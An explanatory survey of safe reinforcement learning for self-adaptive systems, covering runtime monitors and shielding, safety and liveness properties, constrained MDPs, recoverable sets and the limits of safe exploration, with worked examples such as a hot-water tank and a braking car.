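# Reinforcement learning in adaptive systems with strict safety invariants, and the use of runtime monitors

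## Self-adaptive systems, reinforcement learning and monitors

A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour while it runs, without human intervention, in response to changes it observes. For example, a web shop might drop optional features when traffic rises, or a car might adjust its driving to unfamiliar roads. Many such systems also have safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every moment of every run, whatever else about the system changes. A tank must not overflow, for instance, and a vehicle must not hit anyone.

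Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trying actions and recording the resulting rewards, is a common way to build adaptive systems. It is hard to combine with safety invariants because the software learns that an action is harmful by taking it. Its behaviour also keeps changing as it learns, so nobody can inspect the final version beforehand. Much of the research on combining the two therefore adds a monitor, a separate component that observes the running system and checks whether its invariants hold.

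### Behaviour that nobody can write down in advance

*Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) explains that designers usually split a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed part does the work that users care about, and the managing part runs a feedback loop around it. In this loop, which IBM introduced and which is still the reference design, the managing part monitors the managed part and its surroundings, analyses the data to see whether a change is needed, plans the change and executes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the system and its environment.

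That store is the weak point because, in a conventional design, the developers fill it before the system has had any users.

A simulated online tea shop shows what can go wrong. *Adaptable TeaStore* (Bliudze, De Palma and colleagues, 2024) specified the shop as a test case for adaptation. It has essential services, such as the web interface and the database, and optional ones, such as the recommender that suggests further products. *Adaptable Teastore with Energy Consumption Awareness* (De Medeiros, Muñante and colleagues, 2025) analysed the shop's source code and found that one hand-written rule governs the recommender, turning it off when processor use is above 50% and back on when it is below 50%.

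The rule is sensible if the extra load comes from real customers. But Bliudze and colleagues also describe a surge caused by an attack, where the right response includes stricter login checks and circuit breakers, which stop the failure of one service from spreading to others. In a third scenario, the cause is unknown and the best response may combine the other two. Processor load can be 80% in all three cases, so a rule based only on processor load cannot distinguish them.

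A rule can also fail because its author misjudged what the action would do. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a web application that must respond within 500 milliseconds. Its developer guesses that switching off the search function will keep responses within that limit when more than 1,000 people are using the site. The guess is wrong. In the example, the only combination of features that meets the target keeps search on, turns recommendations off and reduces data logging to a minimum. A program that tries combinations at random finds it on the sixth attempt.

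The example involves only six attempts because it is small. Ten features that can each be on or off give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and the best one may differ at each level of load. Developers also add and remove features later, which changes the set of combinations. The underlying problem is that the people who write the rules lack knowledge that only the running system can supply, which Metzger and colleagues call design-time uncertainty.

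Physical systems have the same problem with higher stakes. Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018) use driving as their example in *Keeping Intelligence under Control*. Other drivers behave unpredictably and animals run into the road, so a complete description of what the car should do in every situation is impractical, if it is possible at all. A bad rule in the tea shop slows some pages, but for robots that keep learning in unfamiliar surroundings, even a slight safety violation can be catastrophic, according to *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026).

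The alternative is to stop writing rules for each situation, state what counts as success, and let the system work out the rest.

### Reinforcement learning

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as one of the most widely used machine learning techniques in self-adaptive systems, with applications in data-centre cooling, drone navigation and self-adaptive servers. Its example is a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Riders' trips leave some stations empty and others full, so software has to decide which bikes to move where.

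The learning software is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Researchers describe the interaction between them as a Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- A set of **states** $S$. In the bike simulation a state consists of 38 numbers, among them the bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day.
- A set of **actions** $A$. Here an action names a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, up to ten.
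- **Transition probabilities** $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These cover whatever the agent does not control, such as where riders go next.
- A **reward** $R$, a number the agent receives after each step. The bike agent loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves, so one disappointed rider weighs as much as ten thousand moved bikes.
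- A **discount factor** $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the effect of an action also depends on something that happened three seconds ago, whoever defines the state has to include it in the state.

The designer also chooses the reward, which in software is often based on money. In *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation*, Chen et al. (2026) count the revenue from basic and optional content and the cost of the servers for SWIM, a simulated web application used to test adaptation methods. A "dimmer" sets the proportion of optional content, and turning it down reduces the load on the servers but gives users less of that content. The same quantities could serve as the reward for a learning agent.

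The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, with later rewards discounted. This total is the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives immediately counts in full and a point ten steps later counts for about 0.35. Since chance plays a part in every transition, the agent can only maximise the expected return, the average over all the ways a run might go.

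The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. It can compare actions by their Q-values. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

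At the start it does not know them, so it estimates. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$ and corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the gap between the old estimate and the estimate from the latest step, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of that gap the agent closes in one update. Suppose the bike agent rated an action at −50, then took it and found one bike missing, for a reward of about −100. If the best action in the new state is rated −40 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate from this step is −100 − 36 = −136, which is 86 below the old one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the updated rating is −58.6. The agent therefore lowers its rating of a bad action only after taking it and receiving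 the penalty.

With 38 numbers in each state, there are far too many states for a table, so a neural network usually approximates the Q-values or the policy. Gajcin and colleagues trained their bike agent with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The trained agent behaved sensibly, moving bikes from the two stations where they piled up to the two that kept running short.

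An agent has to explore, that is, take some actions whose value it does not yet know, because if it always took the action with the best current estimate, it would never find out that another one was better. The simplest method picks an action at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-rated action otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and one decision per second, the agent acts at random about three times a minute. This is harmless in a simulator, but Metzger and colleagues point out that an agent that learns online explores on the live system, where a bad action has real consequences.

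How much an agent needs to explore depends on whether it has a model of its environment. In model-based learning it has one, in effect the transition probabilities and rewards, and can compute a good policy from it. Some agents first estimate such a model from experience and then practise on it. In model-free learning the agent knows only what rewards its past actions have brought. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, points out that a model-free agent cannot explicitly predict the effect of its next action and has to gather real experience, which can make exploration dangerous. It also cannot check an action against an invariant beforehand, so any such check has to be made by another component.

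### What a monitor can be for

In software engineering, "monitor" usually means a program that runs alongside another program and follows its execution. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues complain that researchers seldom say which of three uses they have in mind.

The simplest use of a monitor is to collect data. For example, the tool that De Medeiros and colleagues built for the tea shop calculates every two seconds how much energy the shop's services have consumed, and passes the figure on without checking whether it is acceptable. The "monitor" step of the IBM loop is also a monitor in this sense.

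Runtime verification goes further and checks the system's behavior against a stated property. For Metzger's web application, the property would be that every response arrives within 500 milliseconds, and the monitor would report a verdict, perhaps in a log. The system carries on as before unless something else acts on the verdict.

In runtime enforcement, the monitor itself sends commands to the system or stops it from doing anything the specification rules out. Shielding, which often appears in work on safe reinforcement learning, blocks or replaces the learner's unsafe actions. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* classifies it as runtime enforcement.

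Reporting a violation after it happens is nearly useless for a safety invariant, though it is good enough for a slow web page, where the operator can fix the cause and the next page will load faster. A verifier that reports an overflow when the water reaches the floor is correct but too late to prevent it. Enforcing an invariant requires a predictive monitor, which gives its verdict before the violation occurs, and a safe action that the system can take instead.

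### Pairing a learner with a predictive monitor

*Combining machine-learning with invariants assurance techniques for autonomous systems* (2017), a short paper from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, proposed giving part of the decision-making to a reinforcement learning agent. A predictive monitor would check the agent's decisions against the safety-critical requirements while the system runs, and send the results back so that the agent could learn from them. Tests were planned on miniature and real vehicles.

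Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi developed the idea further in 2018 and named it WiseML. Their design puts goals in the reward and leaves invariants to the monitor. A driving agent, for example, earns points for staying in the middle of the lane or holding the desired speed, while the monitor handles invariants such as keeping a certain distance from other vehicles and staying on the road.

At each step, the agent observes the environment and proposes an action. The monitor works out how that action would affect an abstract representation of the system, which it updates from sensor data. If the monitor finds that the action would violate a safety invariant, it blocks the action and sends feedback that lowers the agent's reward, so that the agent should propose fewer such actions in future. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

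Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough monitor may be too slow. While it is still checking whether the car can cross a junction within two seconds, the light may turn red and make the answer useless. A faster monitor may be too crude, for instance if it accounts for a pedestrian but misses the bulky load the pedestrian is carrying. They also describe the monitor's task as blocking actions that will "most probably" violate an invariant. This is a problem because an invariant allows no violations, and a monitor that blocks only the probable ones lets some improbable ones through.

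The 2018 paper contains no implementation. The later framework paper describes it as a preliminary idea without a concrete solution, then provides one and tests it in simulation. The design depends entirely on the abstract representation of the system, and it is hard to tell what that representation should contain for a busy road.

### The hot-water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is shut. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, depending on demand. The controller must never let the tank overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, it must also leave the valve in each new position for at least three seconds.

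A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is. The exact relationship is unknown, which is why the system uses reinforcement learning. Once a second, the agent chooses whether the valve should be open or shut, and it earns more reward when the heater uses less energy. The state must include the water level, the valve's position and, because of the three-second rule, the number of seconds since the valve last moved.

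The level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre each second when it is shut. Alshiekh and colleagues give no probabilities within these ranges, so a controller can compute the worst possible outcome for the next second but not how likely it is.

Without the three-second rule, the task would be almost trivial, since the controller could shut the valve just before the tank was full. With the rule, a valve that has just opened must stay open for three seconds, however high the water rises. A monitor that acts only when the water reaches the brim therefore acts too late, while one that keeps the valve shut far below the brim rules out levels at which the heater might run most cheaply. The problem is to find the levels at which the agent may choose freely and those at which the monitor must choose for it, given the valve's position and the number of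 seconds since the last switch.

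## What it means that an invariant must never be violated

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the requirements on a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a tank will not overflow. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the tank will eventually fill.

One of his examples is a program in which a producer process puts messages into a buffer with room for $b$ messages and a consumer process takes them out. If $n$ is the number of messages in the buffer, the invariant is $0 \le n \le b$. Testing cannot establish it, because the two processes can interleave their steps in an enormous number of ways. He proves that the program starts in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another, so no sequence of steps, however long, can break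 the invariant.

### Violations that show in a finite stretch

Lamport later recalled that his two definitions were informal and that rigorous ones came afterwards. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ and a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

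$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any way of continuing from there. In words, every run that breaks the property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can put things right. For the tank, that stretch ends when the level passes 100 litres.

For a liveness property, by contrast, every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies the property. "Every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property. A monitor that has waited an hour for a response cannot report a violation, because the response may still come. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. If every request must get a response within 500 milliseconds, a monitor can report a violation at millisecond 501.

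Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "reach the destination without hitting anyone" combines the liveness property of reaching the destination with the safety property of not hitting anyone. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies only the safety property. WiseML makes the same split, with the reward covering liveness and the monitor covering safety.

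Alpern and Schneider call the bad event "irremediable", meaning only that it stays in the record of the run. It may cause no physical damage. Breaking a speed limit and crashing both violate a safety property, but Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish them because the vehicle can slow down and carry on after speeding but cannot carry on after a crash.

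An invariant is the simplest safety property because a single state is enough to check it. The current water level shows whether the tank is overflowing. The rule that the valve must hold each new position for three seconds is also a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a switch made after one second. But a single reading of the level and the valve cannot reveal that violation. A valve that is shut now may have been shut for an hour, or it may have opened two seconds ago and closed too early.

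The remedy is to add memory. Alshiekh and colleagues translate such a rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the run and enters an unsafe state if the valve moves too soon. The rule then becomes an ordinary invariant of the tank and automaton together, requiring that the automaton never enter its unsafe state.

### Never, rarely, and little on average

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often replace "never" with a weaker requirement but still use the word "safe". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, of which three matter most here. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $H$ the length of a run.

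- A **hard constraint** permits no violation at any step. In a model with probabilities, this means $\mathbb{P}(s_t \in U) = 0$ for every $t$. The hot-water tank has no probabilities, so the level must stay within bounds for every possible pattern of demand.
- A **chance constraint** limits the probability that a run contains any violation at all: $\mathbb{P}(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H) \le \xi$.
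- An **expected-cost constraint** attaches a cost to unsafe behaviour and limits the average total: $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi$.

Only the hard constraint is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. The others are statements about many runs taken together, so no single run can refute them; for example, one crash is compatible with a crash probability of one in a million.

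A small probability per decision can also become a large one per day. Suppose that each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation, whatever happened before, and that the system makes ten decisions a second. That is 864,000 decisions a day, and the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{864{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.864} \approx 0.58$$

After a week, the chance of at least one violation is 99.8%. To reduce the daily chance to one in a million, the chance per decision would have to be about one in 860 billion.

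The expected number of violations in this example is 0.864 a day, higher than the 0.58 probability of at least one. In general, the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this inequality to replace a chance constraint, which is hard to optimise directly, with a limit on the expected count. The replacement is valid but cautious, because the expected count overstates the chance of a violation when a policy has rare runs with many violations.

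Other replacements are too permissive. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over the run, and notes that meeting this average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a policy that is unsafe for exactly one step in every 1,000-step run is safe 99.9% of the time but violates the invariant in every run.

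Averaging over runs also hides violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns one point of reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right does neither. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run ends with exactly 5. If only the *expected* damage must not exceed 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The average damage is still 5, but about a third of runs exceed 5 and about 13% exceed 10.

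An expected-cost constraint is a sensible choice for energy or wear, where only the total matters. It is not enough for a tank that must not overflow, because it limits only the average cost and can still allow some overflows.

### A penalty sets a price

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract points for them. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 10 more points than the normal route but carries a 1% risk of a crash. With a crash penalty of $p$, the shortcut earns an average of $10 - 0.01p$ points more than the normal route, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it unless $p$ exceeds 1,000.

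The designer might therefore set the penalty at 1,100. But a second shortcut with a crash risk of 0.5% then carries an expected penalty of only 5.5 points, so the agent takes it. For any finite penalty, there is a risk small enough to be worth taking. Discounting weakens the penalty further. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for a crash ten steps after the reward shrinks to about 35% of its value, which raises the threshold for the original shortcut from 1,000 to almost 2,900.

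A penalty therefore still allows a violation when the reward is large enough to outweigh it. That was appropriate for the bike-sharing agent, whose designers wanted to trade off disappointed riders against moved bikes, but no amount of reward can justify violating an invariant.

A very large penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because it can keep the agent from learning the task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a smaller safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The usable range lay somewhere in between, and a designer cannot know where before training.

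### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual alternative is to keep the reward and the cost separate. A constrained Markov decision process, a framework Altman set out in a 1999 book, is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions $C_i$, each with a limit $d_i$. The expected cost $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return with costs in place of rewards. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those with $J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i$ for every $i$.

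Because costs and rewards have the same form, algorithms built for rewards can estimate both. This convenience is a large part of why the framework is popular, but it also means that the constraint limits expected cost. In theory, this limit expresses the hard constraint only if it is set to zero and costs cannot be negative, because an average of zero then requires violations to have probability zero. However, the learning algorithms do not meet the limit exactly, and they estimate the cost from runs in which the agent incurs it.

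Primal-dual, or Lagrangian, methods are a common family of algorithms that multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. After each round of training, the algorithm raises the weight if the measured cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below, so nobody has to guess a penalty. But the weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and Achiam and colleagues point out that the policy is sure to satisfy the constraint only once training has converged. In their experiments, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round, and then its costs rose faster than the weight could adjust.

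Constrained policy optimisation, their own method, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. At each update it looks for a better policy close to the current one, using data from the current policy to predict the cost of the new one, and rejects candidates whose predicted cost is too high. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is then at most

$$J_{C}(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

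Here $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. The bound is higher than the limit $d$, and can be much higher. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the discounted cost of a run cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07.

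The implemented algorithm also relies on approximations that the proof does not cover, so it can take a bad step and produce a policy that breaks the constraint. Sometimes an ordinary update can then bring the average cost back within the limit. If not, the algorithm makes an update that only reduces the cost. Neither kind of update can undo a crash that has already happened. In the experiments, the method kept the average cost close to its limit, and did so much more steadily than the primal-dual method.

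A method's final results don't show whether it exceeded its cost budget during training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tests seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps of training each. It counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below a budget of 25. On one task, a humanoid robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit of 1.41 metres per second. All four methods whose training was analysed in detail ended within the budget on this task, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. For one of them, P3O, the excess averaged over the whole of training was larger than the budget itself.

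In the final results, subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward as a penalty produced policies within the budget in 50% of the combinations of task and difficulty. A Lagrangian method did so in 96%, but it earned little reward. Neither figure measures how often a policy completed an episode without any violation, as an invariant requires.

The strongest recent guarantees for training are probabilistic. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe that most constrained methods do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. Their method can handle a chance constraint, such as a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a small margin. The margin shrinks with more episodes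 per update and less bias in the algorithm's estimates.

Mestres and colleagues' formula requires at least 226,000 episodes for each update if the guarantee is to cover 1,000 updates with 95% probability, with a sampling error of at most one percentage point in the estimated collision probability. A policy with many parameters may need many more. If the constraint allows collisions in 1% of episodes, more than 2,000 of the episodes for each update may end in a collision. This is acceptable in a simulator, where they trained their policies before transferring them to a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

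### Safe now and able to stay safe

A hard constraint needs a different approach, because by the time an agent is about to break it, the agent may have no safe action left. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge.

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $20^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the edge, then even with full braking it will go over two seconds later, at 10 metres per second. The violation is already certain, but a monitor that checks only the current state reports no violation during those two seconds, because the invariant "the car is not over the edge" is still true.

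The states in which the invariant is true now therefore include some from which it cannot stay true. Removing these leaves the recoverable set, the states from which some way of acting keeps the invariant true for ever, whatever the environment does. Formally, it is the largest set $R$ of safe states such that

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \exists a \;\; \forall s' \in E(s,a) : \; s' \in R$$

where $E(s,a)$ contains every state that the environment could produce after action $a$ in state $s$. Alshiekh and colleagues call $R$ the winning region, because they treat control as a game against the environment, and control engineers call it a control invariant set. Engineers can compute it by working backwards from the unsafe states in a model of the environment.

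$R$ has to appear on both sides of the definition because the next state must be recoverable, not just safe. Hamilton and colleagues define their control invariant set as the safe states from which some action leads to another *safe* state, which is too weak if taken literally. If the car decides ten times a second, then 30 metres from the edge every available action leaves it on solid ground at the next decision, so the state passes the test even though the car can no longer avoid going over the edge. The implicit monitors in the same study avoid the problem by simulating a backup controller for many steps ahead and checking that the whole predicted path stays safe.

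Lamport's buffer has the same problem. If the buffer is full and the producer has already passed its check for free space, $n \le b$ is still true, but the producer's next step will violate it. Lamport therefore proves a stronger statement that rules out such states.

His two-part proof also carries over. If the system starts in the recoverable set, and every action it takes leads back into the set however the environment responds, the invariant always holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the system chooses among the permitted actions, so it still applies if the policy is half-trained, acts at random or changes every second. This guarantee suits a learning system much better than one about a particular policy, which would no longer apply after the next update.

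At each decision, the agent must check whether the car's *next* state is recoverable. At 41 metres from the edge the car can still stop, but another tenth of a second at full speed would take it to 39 metres, where it no longer could. The agent must therefore brake at 41 metres, although the car would take about two more seconds to reach the edge at full speed.

### The assumptions behind "never"

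One could object that nothing in the physical world is certain, so the best anyone can offer is a small probability of violation. Tomilin and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, where unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety unattainable. They contrast this with nuclear reactor control, which tolerates no margin for error.

The objection is right about the world, but the claim is conditional. A proof that the tank never overflows has the form "if at most 2 litres flow in each second, and the valve obeys its commands, then no run overflows". It covers every pattern of demand within those limits, including the least likely. If a burst pipe delivers 3 litres a second, the tank may overflow, but the proof remains correct because its condition was not met. Alshiekh and colleagues state this condition explicitly. The model of the environment can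 be coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do.

The probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability that some assumption fails. This only moves the uncertainty from the invariant to the assumptions, but that is useful. For example, engineers can measure the maximum flow through a pipe, install a valve that limits it, and have a sensor raise an alarm if it changes, all without knowing anything about the learned policy. They also do not have to start again each time the policy changes, whereas a claim that the policy itself is safe with a certain probability needs statistical evidence about that policy.

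More cautious assumptions make the recoverable set smaller. On a wet road that halves the car's braking power, the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres, so a monitor that always assumes a wet road makes the car start braking 80 metres from an obstacle even on a dry road, where 40 metres would be enough. Assumptions can be so cautious that the set contains no useful states. If a pedestrian could step out at any distance in front of the car, no moving car would be in a recoverable state, and the only permitted policy would be to stay parked. Designers of driving systems then have to justify a narrower assumption about how pedestrians behave, or accept an invariant weaker than "never hit anyone".

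## Unsafe exploration

Engineers can work out when a car must start braking because they know how quickly its brakes slow it down. A reinforcement learning agent often starts without this kind of knowledge and has to acquire it by exploring, which can itself break the invariant. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent discovers what an action does only by trying it.
2. Some of the available actions violate the invariant.
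3. Nobody can list all of those actions beforehand.

An agent that keeps trying new actions risks violating a safety invariant. However, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) notes that an agent can learn to avoid a catastrophic action without taking it, by being penalized for a similar one.

Most learning theory assumes that catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, is impossible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial-and-error algorithms work only under this assumption.

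### Two environments that look the same

Suppose a heating plant has a valve setting that nobody has tried. In environment A, the setting is harmless and saves energy every day. In environment B, it bursts a pipe, which violates an invariant. The environments are otherwise identical, and the agent does not know which one it is in.

Until the agent tries the setting, any sequence of observations is exactly as likely in A as in B. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, even if it makes some of its choices at random. Let $p$ be the probability that it ever tries the setting. Since $p$ is the same in both environments,

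$$P(\text{violation in B}) = p, \qquad P(\text{no saving in A}) = 1 - p$$

The two probabilities sum to 1, so no learning algorithm can make both of them small. An invariant requires $p = 0$, and an agent with $p = 0$ never gets the saving in A, however long it runs. More experience with the other settings doesn't help, because that experience is the same in A and B.

A designer can always choose $p = 0$ by removing every untested action. The system is then as safe as the remaining actions, but it can adapt only by choosing among actions that somebody has already approved.

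The proof assumes that the agent has no evidence distinguishing A from B before it tries the setting. Methods for safe exploration supply such evidence or assume that B cannot occur. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise note that an agent can avoid all undesirable states during exploration only if it has outside knowledge. The methods differ in where this knowledge comes from and what happens when it is wrong.

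### Simulators, recordings and safe starting policies

The agent can make its mistakes in a simulator without damaging the plant, but whoever builds the simulator has to decide whether the setting bursts the pipe, and therefore whether to simulate A or B. If they simulate A and the real plant is B, the agent will learn to use the setting and then burst a real pipe.

A simulator is therefore only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it. That knowledge may be excellent for a car's brakes, but it is poor for human behavior. Saunders and colleagues argue that accurately simulating humans is infeasible for many tasks, partly because people change their strategy in response to the AI system's actions. They add that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical.

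Recorded data has a similar gap, because the plant's records look the same in A and B if no operator ever used the valve setting. An agent can also learn to imitate recorded human behaviour, and Saunders and colleagues expect this policy to be much safer than a random one. But any difference between the human and the imitation can lead to an unsafe action, and further reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour that the human never showed.

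Another option is to give the agent a policy that is already safe and let it improve from there. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) covers learning with and without such a policy. If the learner knows only that some acceptable policy exists, the aim is for total violations to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. To satisfy the constraints in every episode, the learner must start with a policy that satisfies them by a margin. According to the paper, this is realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. However, the constraints limit expected costs, so satisfying them in every episode does not guarantee that an invariant always holds.

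Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A hot-water tank with its inlet valve shut can lose a litre a second until it runs dry, and a car moving at 20 metres per second needs steering. A better starting policy for the tank would open the valve when the level falls below 30 litres and close it when the level rises above 70. The level then stays far from both limits, and the valve never moves twice within three seconds, because the level takes at least 20 seconds to move between the thresholds.

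This policy is safe, but following it doesn't show whether the heater would cost less to run at 85 litres. To find out, the agent has to depart from the policy, and the two-environment argument applies to the first departure. That departure is safe only if the starting policy could still take over afterwards and keep the tank within bounds. Checking this requires knowing how fast the water can rise, which is a fact about the environment, not the policy.

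### Danger that increases gradually

An agent may not need to try a dangerous action if a milder version already gives a warning. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. It represents safety as a number $r(s)$ that must stay above a threshold $h$ in every state the agent visits. The agent does not know $r$ in advance, but it can take noisy measurements of it in its current state.

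The central assumption is that similar states are similarly safe. If $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a new state $s$ is safe whenever some known state $s'$ satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

where $l(s')$ is a cautious estimate of $r(s')$ and $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the states. For example, if a state is at least 5 units above the threshold and safety changes by at most 1 unit per metre, everything within 5 metres is safe. The agent can go there, take another measurement and extend the known area further.

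The cautious estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate for every state and a margin of uncertainty that is narrower near earlier measurements. Before visiting a new state, the algorithm checks that it is safe, that the agent can reach it through safe states, and that the agent can get back. The last check excludes places like the floor of a steep crater, where a rover would be undamaged but unable to leave. The algorithm then measures the state with the most uncertain estimate among the permitted states that might extend the known area.

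Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. This guarantee is a chance constraint on the whole run, which is stronger than a limit on average cost but weaker than an invariant. It requires considerable prior knowledge: a starting area known to be safe, a known and deterministic result for every movement, and limits on both the measurement noise and how abruptly safety can change. They call the task impossible without any prior knowledge.

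A simulated rover used the algorithm to explore a digital map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, moving one metre at a time without knowing the heights in advance. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. In 525 rounds it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return soon got stuck. A random explorer and a version that ignored the slope limit both attempted unsafe moves.

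The proof does not cover this experiment, however, because Turchetta and colleagues used a narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires. They did so because the full margin makes the rover very cautious. They aimed for safety at each step, not over the whole run. Under the statistical model, a move that barely passes the test still has about an 8% chance of exceeding the 25-degree limit, though the gap between 25 and 30 degrees gives some protection. They also had to tune the model's settings to the terrain.

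In the heating plant, the smoothness assumption would rule out environment B if a slightly lower valve setting had left the pressure far below the limit. The assumption fails where safety changes suddenly, as it often does in software. Switching on one more feature can overload a server that was running well within its capacity, and it is unclear how to define the distance between two combinations of features.

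### Staying where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that safe exploration means preserving the agent's ability to return to earlier states. They give the example of a person learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first keeps it so low that switching off the motor would still land it safely. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash.

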